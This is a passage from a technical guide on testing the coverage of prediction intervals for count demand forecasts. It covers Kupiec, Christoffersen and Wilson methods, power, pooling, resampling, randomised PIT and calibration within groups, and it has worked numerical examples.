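LR = 2 × [x ln(x/(np)) + (n − x) ln((n − x)/(n(1 − p)))]

The statistic is zero when the observed rate equals p and grows as the two move apart. In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

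The Wilson interval gives the range of true coverage rates that are compatible with the result. If c is the empirical coverage and z = 1.96, its limits are

[c + z²/(2n) ± z√(c(1 − c)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Wilson's interval is more reliable for small samples than the familiar c ± 1.96√(c(1 − c)/n). With no misses in 52 weeks, the familiar formula gives a zero-width interval at 100%, while Wilson's gives 93.1% to 100%.

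Suppose the intervals cover 90 of 100 outcomes in a backtest, leaving 10 misses where 5 were expected. The two terms in Kupiec's formula are 10 ln(10/5) = 6.93 and 90 ln(90/95) = −4.87. Doubling their unrounded sum gives 4.13. The table compares this result with a year of weekly forecasts that covered 47 of 52 outcomes.

| | 90 of 100 covered | 47 of 52 covered |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10.0% | 9.6% |
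| Kupiec statistic | 4.13 | 1.86 |
| Kupiec p-value | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Exact p-value, outcomes no more likely | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Exact p-value, doubled tail | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Wilson interval for coverage | 82.6% to 94.5% | 79.4% to 95.8% |

The two backtests have almost the same miss rate, but only the longer one gives much evidence against the interval. Even that evidence is borderline, since the two exact p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05. The shorter backtest is consistent with 95% coverage, but also with 80%, so reporting that the intervals "passed" would be misleading without the Wilson range.

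Kupiec's test is awkward when there are no misses because, as Campbell points out, the formula then involves the logarithm of zero. Treating that term as zero gives a statistic of 5.33 for 52 weeks without a miss, which is significant at the 5% level, yet a correct 95% interval has a 6.9% chance of producing that result. With 52 forecasts, this version of the test rejects correct intervals 8.4% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. The exact test is safer for a year or two of weekly data.

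All of these error rates assume that the forecaster chose the length of the test in advance. They no longer hold if someone checks after each new outcome and stops at the first alarm, as Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) note in *Bet on Features*.

### How many forecasts a test needs

A test has little value if it would probably miss a serious fault. Its power is the probability that it detects a fault of a given size, and planners often aim for 80%. Suppose true coverage is 90%, so the miss rate is 10% instead of 5%. In large samples, the test rejects when the observed miss rate is more than 1.96 standard errors above 0.05, with the standard error calculated at 0.05. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true rate of 0.10 must lie 0.84 of its own standard errors above it:

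0.05 + 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/n) = 0.10 − 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90/n)

Solving for n gives

√n = (1.96 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.300)/0.05 ≈ 13.6

so the backtest needs about 185 independent forecasts. The approximation is slightly optimistic. Misses come in whole numbers, and the exact power with 185 forecasts is 76%.

That is more than three and a half years of weekly one-step forecasts for a single item. With only one year of forecasts, Kupiec's test would detect 90% coverage about a quarter of the time. Detecting a smaller shortfall, such as 93% coverage, requires far more data, about 1,030 forecasts by the same formula.

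Banks have the same difficulty with their rarer misses. Campbell reports Kupiec's finding that a year of daily data gives only a 65% chance of detecting a model whose losses exceed the limit on 3% of days instead of 1%. Two years of data raise the chance to roughly 90%. Lopez (1998) simulated 250-day tests of several wrong models in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*. In 52% of simulations, the test of the overall miss rate rejected a model that wrongly assumed constant variance. It rejected a model with a smoothed variance close to the true variance in only 5%, the rate at which it would reject a correct model.

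For stock decisions, testing the upper miss rate can take far fewer forecasts than testing total coverage. For the slow-moving item's Normal interval, the formula gives about 15,300 forecasts to detect total coverage of 94.5% instead of 95%, but only about 275 to detect an upper miss rate of 5.5% instead of 2.5%.

### Misses that cluster in time

Prediction intervals can have the right overall miss rate even if they miss for several weeks in a row. This happens when demand jumps to a new level and the model adapts slowly. Consecutive misses are worse for the shop than the same number of scattered ones, because a run of high-demand weeks uses up the safety stock before the next delivery can replace it. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticised earlier work for testing only the overall coverage, and proposed a test for whether misses depend on earlier misses.

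The test sorts each pair of consecutive weeks by whether the first was covered or missed and whether the second was. Take 100 one-week-ahead forecasts with 5 misses, where the first and last weeks are covered. The 99 pairs might look like this:

| | Next week covered | Next week missed | Chance of a miss next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a covered week | 91 | 3 | 3.2% |
| After a missed week | 3 | 2 | 40% |

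If misses are independent, the two chances in the last column should be equal apart from random variation. Write n01 for the number of covered weeks followed by a miss, n11 for the number of misses followed by a miss, and n00 and n10 for the corresponding pairs that end in a covered week. Let π0 and π1 be the two chances in the last column and π the miss rate over all pairs. The test statistic, rearranged from the form in *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022), is

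LR_ind = 2 × [n00 ln(1 − π0) + n01 ln π0 + n10 ln(1 − π1) + n11 ln π1 − (n00 + n10) ln(1 − π) − (n01 + n11) ln π]

In the example, the statistic is 6.30, which gives a p-value of 0.012 from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Kupiec's statistic for the same 100 forecasts is exactly zero because coverage is exactly 95%. The chi-squared approximation can be inaccurate when there are few misses, so *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2009) uses simulated p-values throughout. In this example, the approximation is close. If the five misses fell in random weeks, two or more of them would directly follow another miss in 1.2% of arrangements.

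*Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) found that interval forecasts of interest rates often failed the independence test even though their coverage looked accurate.

Adding Kupiec's statistic to LR_ind gives a joint test of the overall miss rate and independence, with two degrees of freedom. The joint test can detect either a wrong miss rate or dependence between misses, but when only one of these problems is present, it is less powerful than the test for that problem alone. In the example, its p-value is 0.043, compared with 0.012 for the independence test. Campbell gives a similar case where the overall miss rate is 5%, but the chance of a miss is 20% after a miss and 4.2% otherwise. With a year of daily data, the independence test detects this dependence 56% of the time and the joint test 50%.

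Christoffersen's test compares only neighbouring periods, so it may not detect a problem if an interval for daily sales fails mainly on Saturdays, which are seven days apart. Berkowitz and colleagues describe two broader tests. One checks the correlation between misses at several lags together. The other regresses the misses on earlier misses and on anything else known when the forecast was made. The regression test did best overall in their simulations, which they modelled on a large bank's trading results. Dumitrescu and colleagues divide the sequence into blocks and compare the number of misses per block with a binomial distribution. This can reveal dependence between any two periods in the same block.

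### Forecasts that overlap

Independent misses are the right standard only for one-step forecasts. If a shop issues a four-week-ahead forecast every week, it makes the week 5 forecast in week 1 and the week 6 forecast in week 2, both before weeks 3, 4 and 5. A jump in demand in week 3 can make both forecasts miss, even if the model is correct and used properly. When the level of demand follows a random walk, meaning that each week's change is independent of the last, the two forecast errors share three of their four weekly changes and have a correlation of 0.75.

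For forecasts h periods ahead, *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) requires only h-independence, which allows misses less than h periods apart to depend on each other. Applying the ordinary tests to all the four-week-ahead forecasts together would exaggerate the evidence and could lead the forecaster to mistake harmless clustering for a fault. The forecaster can instead split the forecasts into four series, each containing every fourth forecast, and test each series separately. Rejecting only if the smallest of the four p-values is below 0.0125 keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less. However, a year of forecasts gives only 13 per series, far too few to detect anything but a gross fault.

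### Many items on the same dates

Pooling items gives more results, but misses on the same day tend to occur together because the items share the weather, holidays and the number of customers in the shop. A shop with 100 items and 50 days of one-day-ahead forecasts has 5,000 results, well above the 185 it needs, but they carry less information than 5,000 independent ones.

The design effect measures the loss. Let m be the number of items per date and ρ the correlation between the misses of two items on the same date. The variance of the number of misses on one date is

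m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The last factor, the design effect, is 1 if the items are independent and m if they always miss together. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05, it is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. If the days are independent of each other, the 5,000 forecasts therefore carry about as much information as 5,000/5.95 ≈ 840 independent ones.

Adjusting for dependence between forecasts can change whether the test rejects 95% coverage. If the pooled coverage is 94.0%, the p-value is about 0.001 when the test treats the 5,000 forecasts as independent, but about 0.18 when it uses the effective sample size of 840.

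Each additional item helps less than the one before. However many items the shop includes, each day's forecasts count as at most 1/ρ independent forecasts, which is 20 when ρ is 0.05. Fifty days therefore count as at most 1,000 independent forecasts, even with 30,000 items, and only adding more dates can raise that limit.

The forecaster can estimate the design effect by dividing the variance of the daily miss rate by p(1 − p)/m, its variance if items were independent. In the example, the standard deviation of the daily miss rate would be 2.2 percentage points with independent items and 5.3 points with a correlation of 0.05. Even a correlation this small is therefore easy to see in a plot of daily miss rates.

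Testing each item separately keeps correlation between items out of each test, but each test then has only 50 forecasts, and at the 5% level about 5 of 100 correct sets of intervals will fail by chance. Separate tests also don't show whether the intervals hold jointly, as *Generalized Dynamic Factor Models and Volatilities* (2018) stresses. If misses were independent, all 100 items would fall inside correct 95% intervals on only 0.6% of days.

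### Resampling whole dates

In most pooled backtests, the simplest way to allow for dependence between items is to resample whole dates. The forecaster draws 50 dates at random with replacement from the 50 in the test, keeps every item's result for each date drawn, and calculates the coverage. After several thousand repetitions, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these coverages give an approximate 95% range for the true coverage. Keeping each date whole preserves the correlation between items, so the forecaster does not need to estimate ρ or assume that it is the same for every pair. The same resamples give ranges for the upper and lower miss rates.

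Resampling individual items gives a range that shows how the result might change with a different set of products in the same weeks, but a shop usually wants to know how its own products will do in other weeks. Iyer and Dabbeeru resampled items within each test window to compare the accuracy of their models, and they point out that this treats the items as the sample and leaves out the variation between windows.

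Resampling dates fails when there are too few of them. Iyer and Dabbeeru had four to six test windows per data set and describe this as a thin basis for resampling. Four windows give only 35 distinct resamples, and none can have a coverage outside the range observed across those windows. The method also fails if the backtest contains no misses, because every resample then has 100% coverage and the resulting interval has no width. The Wilson interval, calculated with the effective number of forecasts, is more useful in that case, although the forecaster has to take ρ from other data.

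Resampling can also fail when dates are dependent. If a heatwave causes misses for a week, drawing single days breaks up the run and makes the range too narrow. The forecaster should then draw blocks of consecutive dates that are longer than the dependence lasts and, when forecasts overlap, at least as long as the forecast horizon. Longer blocks leave fewer to draw from: fifty days contain only seven whole weeks, so a daily backtest with week-long disturbances needs to run for many months before resampling gives a reliable range. Resampling also can't show how the intervals perform in conditions missing from the test period, so a test on 50 days in February and March gives no evidence about coverage in December.

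## Testing coverage when the data are whole numbers

The standard tests compare the miss rate with 5%. The interval from a correct count forecast rarely has exactly 95% coverage, so 5% is usually the wrong rate to test against. With enough data, the tests will therefore reject correct forecasts, and they can also pass incorrect ones if the error happens to bring coverage close to 95%.

### Why exactly 95% is out of reach

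Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis (2025), in *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*, give an example in which an air-quality level takes the values 0 to 5. The probabilities for tomorrow's level are 58%, 20%, 11%, 9%, 1% and 1%. The set {0, 1, 2} has probability 0.89, and adding level 3 raises it to 0.98. No set has probability exactly 0.95, because no combination of levels left out has probabilities that add up to 0.05. More data would not change this, since these are the true probabilities.

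Demand forecasts have the same problem. The table gives the equal-tailed interval for negative binomial demand with r = 1, using the true mean each time.

| Mean μ | Interval | Missed below | Missed above | Model-implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 0 to 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 0 to 16 | 0% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 20 | 0 to 75 | 0% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
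| 100 | 2 to 370 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 95.5% |

Coverage exceeds 95% for two reasons. At small means, each extra unit adds a lot of probability, so the upper limit overshoots. This effect has almost disappeared at a mean of 20, but coverage is still 97.5% because the lower limit is zero and demand cannot fall below it. A correct interval can therefore miss 2.5% of the time instead of 5%, even for an item that sells quite well.

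Faymonville and colleagues propose fixing the set of outcomes instead of the probability. The user picks the set, and the forecaster estimates its probability and gives a confidence interval for that estimate. For example, a shop with room for 12 units would want the probability that next week's demand will be 12 or less. The estimate can come from a fitted count model or, if each week depends only on the one before, from past frequencies. Suppose the shop sold 3 units this week and had 40 earlier weeks with 3 sales, 38 of which were followed by a week with 12 sales or fewer. The estimate is 95%, and Wilson's formula gives a confidence interval of 83.5% to 98.6%. Faymonville and colleagues instead use the bootstrap, which re-estimates the probability on simulated or resampled histories, and one of their versions allows for a wrong model. The method suits a buyer whose stock level is already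 fixed, but it is less useful for checking intervals that a forecasting program has already issued.

### Comparing with the coverage the model implies

The simplest fix is to compare empirical coverage with the model-implied coverage instead of 95%. If F(k) is the forecast probability that demand is k or less, the model-implied coverage of an interval from L to U is F(U) − F(L − 1).

The justification is auto-calibration, which *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) describes as the strongest form of calibration. A forecast is auto-calibrated if, over all the occasions when the forecaster issues a particular distribution, outcomes follow that distribution. Intervals with a model-implied coverage of 97.7% must then contain 97.7% of outcomes. This coverage is easy to check, even though auto-calibration is hard to check in full.

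Whether a model looks well calibrated can depend on the coverage target. *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016) includes a Poisson distribution with mean 0.4 and a negative binomial with the same mean and r = 0.2. Suppose demand follows the negative binomial but the forecaster uses the Poisson. The Poisson interval is 0 to 2, and it contains demand on 95.3% of days, which is very close to 95%. But the Poisson model gives this interval a probability of 99.2%, so misses are about six times as frequent as the model implies. The correct negative binomial interval is 0 to 4, with coverage of 98.5%, so it would look too wide if compared with 95%.

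In a real backtest the mean changes from forecast to forecast, and so does the probability of a miss. If forecast t has a model-implied miss probability p_t and the misses are independent, then

expected misses = Σ p_t

variance of the number of misses = Σ p_t(1 − p_t)

The number of misses follows what statisticians call a Poisson binomial distribution, the binomial's extension to unequal probabilities. To calculate it exactly, start with a probability of 1 for no misses and update the probabilities one forecast at a time:

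new P(j misses) = (1 − p_t) × old P(j misses) + p_t × old P(j − 1 misses)

For example, a test set might contain 300 forecasts with r = 1, 200 with a mean of 1 and 100 with a mean of 4. Their miss probabilities are 1.6% and 2.3% respectively, so a correct model should produce about 5.4 misses, with a standard deviation of 2.3. At the 5% target rate, the expected number would be 15. The table compares two possible results, using Kupiec's test for the 5% target and the doubled tail probability of the Poisson binomial distribution for the model's own miss probabilities.

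| Misses | Empirical coverage | p-value against 5% | p-value against model-implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.3% | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 96.0% | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The usual test firmly rejects the forecast with five misses, even though the model predicts about that many. It would pass the forecast with twelve misses, although that is more than twice the expected number and suggests that the forecast's upper tail is too light.

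The same sums can be used to test each side separately, with 1 − F(U) as the probability of an upper miss and F(L − 1) as the probability of a lower one. If items share dates, their misses are still correlated, so the forecaster has to increase the variance or resample whole dates, as before.

### Testing each limit with two inequalities

Sometimes the forecaster has only the two limits and no distribution to go with them. Each limit can still be tested as a quantile. A number q is a correct α quantile of demand Y if

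P(Y < q) ≤ α ≤ P(Y ≤ q)

For a continuous outcome, the probability of falling below the α-quantile q equals the probability of falling at or below it, so both must be α. For counts, the two differ by the probability that demand equals q. As Antonov and colleagues point out, the probability that demand is at or below a correct quantile therefore need not be exactly α.

For the slow-moving item with μ = 4 and r = 1, the upper limit of 16 is correct at α = 97.5% because demand is below 16 in 97.2% of weeks and at most 16 in 97.7%. A limit of 15 fails the right-hand inequality and a limit of 17 fails the left-hand one.

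In a backtest this becomes two one-sided binomial tests:

- If sales are above the limit in significantly more than 2.5% of forecasts, the limit is too low.
- If sales are at or above the limit in significantly fewer than 2.5% of forecasts, the limit is too high.

Running each test at the 2.5% level keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less. 2.5% of 400 independent forecasts is 10. If the shop used the Normal interval's top whole number, 12, it would expect sales above the limit in about 22 weeks, and a count of 22 such weeks has a p-value of about 0.0006. If it used 25, it would expect sales of 25 or more in only one or two weeks, and a count of 2 has a p-value of about 0.003.

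At the lower end, the inequalities show why a target of 2.5% lower misses makes no sense for slow sellers. A lower limit of zero is correct at α = 2.5% if and only if at least 2.5% of periods have no sales, even though sales can never fall below it.

The quantile level used to test a limit has to match the rule that produced the limit. The upper end of this item's shortest 95% set is 13. Demand is below 13 in 94.5% of weeks and at most 13 in 95.6%, so this limit should be tested as a 95% quantile.

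These tests need very little information, but they can miss large errors. If an item sells nothing on 98% of days, its 97.5% quantile is zero whether customers buy one unit or fifty on the remaining days, so a forecast that gets this amount wrong still passes.

Another way to handle ties is to count an outcome below the quantile as one hit and an outcome equal to it as half a hit. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) uses this rule for monthly applications in 27 countries, with 100 one-month-ahead forecasts per country. Average coverage was 94.8% at the 95% quantile and 98.7% at the 99% quantile. The lower quantiles were less accurate for some countries. In Hungary, for example, coverage at the 1% quantile was 11%.

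Half weights distort measured coverage only slightly when each count has a small probability, but too much for slow sellers. Under a Poisson distribution with mean 0.2, the correct 97.5% quantile is 1. Demand is zero 81.9% of the time and one 16.4% of the time, so the measured coverage of the correct quantile under the half-weight rule is only 90.1%. To get 97.5%, the forecaster would have to count about 95% of the ones as hits.

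### Randomised hits

Randomisation applies the right weight automatically. For each outcome y, the forecaster draws a random number V, uniform between 0 and 1, and calculates

U = F(y − 1) + V[F(y) − F(y − 1)]

This is the randomised probability integral transform (PIT). V sets a random point between F(y − 1) and F(y), the cumulative probabilities just below and at the observed count y.

Suppose the slow-moving item sells nothing in a week. F(−1) is 0 and F(0) is 0.2, so U can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If V is 0.35, U is 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07, which lies between 0.025 and 0.975, so the week counts as covered. If V were 0.10, U would be 0.02 and the same zero would count as a lower miss.

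A fifth of weeks have no sales, and on average one in eight of those weeks counts as a lower miss, so the lower miss rate is exactly 2.5%. Sales of 17 or more units always count as an upper miss, and sales of 16 units count as one if V is above 0.56, so the upper miss rate is also 2.5%. Total coverage is therefore exactly 95%, and the standard tests can use their usual target.

The method works because U is uniform when the forecast is correct. Any value u between 0 and 1 lies in the step from F(y − 1) to F(y) for some count y. Counts smaller than y always give a U below u, and their total probability is F(y − 1). The count y gives a U below u only when V places U in the part of the step below u, which adds probability u − F(y − 1). The probability that U is below u is therefore u, as uniformity requires.

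A Normal forecast must first be converted to probabilities for whole numbers. A common method gives each whole number k the Normal probability between k − 0.5 and k + 0.5, and assigns everything below 0.5 to zero. With the correct mean and variance for this item, the converted Normal has randomised miss rates of 5.2% at the upper end and 2.3% at the lower end. Its randomised coverage is therefore 92.5%, clearly short of 95%, while its ordinary coverage of 94.5% shows little of this shortfall.

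Anyone who programs the formula should check that it starts from F(y − 1), because *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) and the R help page *pit_histogram_sample* both print a version that starts from F(y). Taken literally, that version would place the zero between 0.2 and 0.4 and could give values above 1 for large counts.

Randomisation adds noise unrelated to the forecast. In a year with ten zero-sales weeks, there is a 26% chance that none of the zeros is counted as a lower miss and a 12% chance that three or more are. Two analysts with the same forecasts and the same sales could therefore report different results. Fixing the random seed makes the result reproducible, but it still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed. It is better to repeat the draws many times and report how much the p-value varies.

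### A trial with forecasts known to be correct

Antonov and colleagues compared the treatments of ties in a simulation. They generated 1,000 series of daily negative binomial demand, each 1,460 days long, with weekly and yearly seasonality, promotions and price changes. They computed the forecasts from the true parameters, giving the exact quantile at each whole-percent level from 1% to 99%, so every rejection was a false alarm.

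The trial had two versions, a high-count one with baseline demand of about 400 units a day and a low-count one with 0.75. It used betting tests, which remain valid even if someone checks them every day. Each test starts with one unit of imaginary money, bets that the forecast is wrong, and rejects the forecast if the money ever grows to 20 units. If a test's assumptions hold, it rejects a correct forecast at most 5% of the time.

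The exact-hit test assumed that demand would be at or below the quantile exactly α of the time. A second test used the inequalities, averaging two betting accounts, one for too many outcomes below the quantile and one for too few at or below it. The third used randomised hits. Antonov and colleagues found that the exact-hit test rejected correct forecasts too often in the low-count version, while the other two tests stayed valid in both versions.

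The size of the steps explains this. With a mean of 0.75 and r = 15, the value on ordinary days, demand is zero 48% of the time. Zero is therefore the correct quantile at every level from 1% to 48%. At the 30% level, the exact-hit test compares the hit rate with 30%, but the correct quantile produces hits on 48% of days, so over 1,460 days the test will almost certainly reject it. At a mean of 400, no single count has a probability much above 0.4%, and the mismatch is too small to matter much.

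The trial gives good reason not to use exact-hit tests on slow sellers, but it doesn't show that randomised hits are always the best choice. Randomised hits require the full predictive distribution, and the trial used the true one. The test based on the inequalities requires only the issued quantiles and the outcomes, so a wholesaler could run it on a retailer's forecasts without seeing the model.

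### Reading PIT histograms

A histogram can show the randomised values from many forecasts. If the forecasts are correct, the bars are level apart from random variation. The histogram's shape can suggest what is wrong with the forecasts because it covers the whole distribution, whereas an interval test covers only two points.

The noise from V is avoidable here. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009) proposed a non-randomised PIT, which spreads each outcome evenly over its step instead of picking one point. Jia, Kechagias and colleagues (2020), in *Count Time Series Modeling with Gaussian Copulas*, write it out for count series. An observed count y contributes

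- 0 at values u up to F(y − 1);
- [u − F(y − 1)] / [F(y) − F(y − 1)] at values between F(y − 1) and F(y);
- 1 at values from F(y) upwards.

The forecaster averages these contributions over all forecasts. The height of each bar is the increase in this average across its bin. With ten bins, a week of zero sales for the slow-moving item adds half an observation to each of the first two bins. A week with 3 sales covers the range from 0.488 to 0.590, so it adds 12% of an observation to the fifth bin and 88% to the sixth.

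*New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) shows that the non-randomised version is the limit of averaging over more and more random draws, and that removing the noise gives more powerful tests. But the spread-out contributions are no longer independent uniform values, so a standard test of uniformity does not apply to them directly. A sensible approach is to plot the non-randomised version and use randomised values where a test needs them. The R function described in R Documentation's *Non-Randomized Version of the PIT Histogram (for Count Data)* draws the plot from the observed counts and the cumulative probabilities. It also checks that the cumulative probability at −1 is zero, a check that an unconverted Normal forecast fails.

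The next table gives the expected share of observations in five equal bins for a correct forecast and three wrong ones.

| Demand | Forecast | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial, μ = 4, r = 1 | Same distribution | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Negative binomial, μ = 4, r = 1 | Poisson, μ = 4 | 45.5% | 11.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% | 25.5% |
| Poisson, μ = 4 | Negative binomial, μ = 4, r = 1 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 31.9% | 44.7% | 9.7% |
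| Negative binomial, μ = 4, r = 1 | Negative binomial, μ = 3, r = 1 | 16.0% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 20.4% | 28.6% |

The Poisson forecast of overdispersed demand produces a U shape, with too many outcomes at both ends. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) explains that this shape usually means the forecast distribution is too narrow. If a negative binomial forecast produces it, the first thing to check is whether r is too large.

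A hump means the forecast is too wide, so outcomes rarely reach its tails. In the table the hump is off-centre because the forecast is much more skewed than the demand. A forecaster who sees a hump should check whether r is too small, perhaps because the model treated promotions or seasonal peaks as random variation.

A slope suggests bias, with demand tending to be higher than forecast if the bars rise to the right and lower if they fall. A slope can also appear when the forecast distribution has the right mean but the wrong shape, so it is worth comparing average sales with the average forecast before adjusting anything.

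Wide bins can hide faults in the tails. The upper miss rate of a 95% interval depends on the share of PIT values above 0.975, but the last of ten bins starts at 0.9. If 5% of values are above 0.975 and another 5% are between 0.9 and 0.975, the last bar has the right height even though the upper miss rate is twice its target. Forty bins would separate the outer 2.5% on each side, but they need more data.

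### Pooling many items

One item rarely has enough history for a clear histogram, so forecasters usually combine items. *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting* (Kolassa, 2016) applies the randomised PIT to two data sets of daily retail sales. According to Kolassa's slides on the work, each data set contained 1,000 series from a European retailer, and the forecasts extended up to 100 days ahead. The forecasting methods included using past sales from the same weekday, a Poisson regression and a negative binomial regression.

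Kolassa pooled all the PIT values for each method and tested whether they were uniform. Kolassa also tested each series separately and compared the test statistics. All three methods gave too little probability to high sales at both retailers, so their upper limits would tend to be too low.

The PIT showed differences that the usual error measures would not have shown. The Poisson and negative binomial distributions with mean 0.4 used earlier have the same mean and the same median, zero, so they give the same point forecasts. But the chance of selling more than 3 units is 0.08% under the Poisson and 2.6% under the negative binomial, about 34 times as high.

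Testing each series separately helps catch faults that cancel when the series are pooled. If half the items have intervals that are too narrow and half have intervals that are too wide, their U-shaped and humped histograms can combine into a nearly flat one. Each separate test has less data, so it is more useful for finding badly forecast items than for confirming that an item is forecast well.

The number of PIT values can also make a coverage check look more precise than it is. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023) draws 30 randomised values for each of 28 daily forecasts, which gives 840 values per series. The extra draws reduce the noise from randomisation, but the 840 values still come from only 28 outcomes. Forecasts made on the same date can also have correlated errors, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* warns may invalidate a test of uniformity.

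### What a flat histogram leaves open

*Calibration diagnostics for point process models via the probability integral transform* (2013) notes that a flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient for a correct count forecast. One reason is that it doesn't penalise vagueness. A forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution of demand every week can get a flat histogram while ignoring everything known about the week ahead. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* therefore recommends also checking how concentrated the forecasts are, using proper scoring rules, which penalise both misplaced and needlessly wide distributions.

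Conditional coverage can be wrong even when average coverage is correct, which is why *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) calls correct average coverage a fairly weak requirement. Even auto-calibration does not remove this problem. Resin and colleagues describe auto-calibration as the strongest property that involves only the forecast and the outcome, so any stronger property must use other information, such as the calendar.

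The slow-moving item shows how large the gap can be. Suppose its negative binomial demand comes from a Poisson rate that varies by week, and the shop knows each week's rate in advance from its promotion plan. A forecaster who ignores the plan and always issues the negative binomial with μ = 4 and r = 1 will get a flat PIT histogram. The interval of 0 to 16 will also have its model-implied coverage of 97.7%, and its upper limit will satisfy both inequalities. But in a week when the rate is 12, demand exceeds 16 units with probability 10%, about four times the intended risk. In a week when the rate is 1, demand almost never exceeds 16.

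## Coverage within groups, at longer horizons and for totals

Average coverage can look right when intervals are too narrow on promotion days and too wide on all others. To detect this, the forecaster splits the backtest into groups and calculates the miss rates in each. Miss rates also need to be calculated separately for each forecast horizon, because analysts often pool horizons. Intervals for totals over several weeks or stores need a separate test, since correct intervals for the parts do not guarantee a correct interval for the sum.

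### Choosing the groups

A group should depend only on what the forecaster knew when issuing the forecast. Four groupings are useful in most demand backtests:

- Predicted volume shows whether the spread grows with the mean at the right rate.
- Promotion status shows whether the model allows for the extra uncertainty that promotions bring.
- Weekday shows whether the model treats busy and quiet days alike, and season does the same over the year.
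- Forecast horizon shows whether the intervals widen fast enough as the forecast looks further ahead.

Grouping by actual sales is invalid because it makes correct forecasts look wrong. For the slow-moving item with μ = 4 and r = 1, the correct interval is 0 to 16. Sales reach 10 units or more in 10.7% of weeks. In those weeks, 21% of outcomes are above the interval, compared with none in all other weeks. The forecast is exactly right, but the split puts every miss in the high-sales group, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the model fails when demand is high.

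The same error has less obvious forms. If an analyst ranks products by average sales during the test period, some reach the top group because they happened to sell unusually well, so that group has too many upper misses. Ranking them by predicted sales, or by sales before the test began, avoids this. Recorded temperature is also unsuitable for grouping because the forecaster did not know it in advance, but the temperature forecast available at the time is valid.

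### Testing several groups at once

Suppose a backtest contains 1,000 independent one-day-ahead forecasts, 200 of them for promotion days. The products sell fast enough that the target miss rate is 2.5% on each side. The table gives the number of misses, the miss rate and its 95% Wilson range.

| Group | Forecasts | Below the interval | Above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 1,000 | 25 (2.5%, range 1.7% to 3.7%) | 26 (2.6%, range 1.8% to 3.8%) |
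| Ordinary days | 800 | 22 (2.8%, range 1.8% to 4.1%) | 10 (1.3%, range 0.7% to 2.3%) |
| Promotion days | 200 | 3 (1.5%, range 0.5% to 4.3%) | 16 (8.0%, range 5.0% to 12.6%) |

Overall coverage is 94.9%, with almost equal numbers of misses above and below the interval. But on promotion days, demand exceeds the upper limit about three times as often as it should. The average hides this because demand exceeds the limit too rarely on ordinary days.

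Testing several groups raises the chance of a false alarm, so the p-values need a correction. Holm's method sorts them from smallest to largest. With four tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The upper miss rate on promotion days has an exact p-value of about 0.0001, well below 0.0125. The upper miss rate on ordinary days has a p-value of 0.02, which would be significant in a single test but is above the next threshold of 0.0167. There is strong evidence that the upper limits are too low on promotion days, but only suggestive evidence that they are too high on ordinary days.

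The number of tests grows quickly when groupings are combined. Seven weekdays, two promotion states, four volume bands and four horizons make 224 combinations, or 448 tests if each side of the interval is tested separately. About 22 of these could reject at the 5% level even if every interval were correct. Splitting by one factor at a time gives only 17 groups and 34 tests, and each group is much larger.

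Holm's method may be too strict for screening thousands of products. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is designed to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged products to 5%. With m tests, it finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and flags the k products with the smallest p-values. This suits a forecaster who will investigate each flagged product before changing anything.

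Small groups remain a problem whichever correction the forecaster uses, because detecting coverage of 90% takes about 185 independent forecasts per group, and more after a correction. Promotions often run in all stores on the same days, so 10,000 promotion forecasts may come from only ten dates. The forecaster should therefore resample whole dates within each group and, for slow sellers, replace the 2.5% targets with the model-implied miss rates. If a group looks suspicious only after the forecaster has seen the results, it needs a new test on later data.

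### Calibration across predicted volumes

In *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning*, Wick, Kerzel and colleagues (2020) checked Walmart sales forecasts in this way. They predicted the daily sales of 100 food products in ten stores two days ahead, training on data from 2013 to 2015 and testing on January to May 2016. One machine-learning model estimated the mean and another estimated r, which together gave a negative binomial distribution for each product, store and day. They compared these distributions with Poisson distributions that had the same means.

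The negative binomial clearly did better overall, scoring 0.967 against the Poisson's 0.850 on a scale where 1 means a perfectly flat PIT histogram. Wick and colleagues then measured how often sales fell below each of six predicted quantiles, from 10% to 97%, for each weekday and each range of predicted means. By weekday, the negative binomial did fairly well, though it tended to forecast too much for Sundays.

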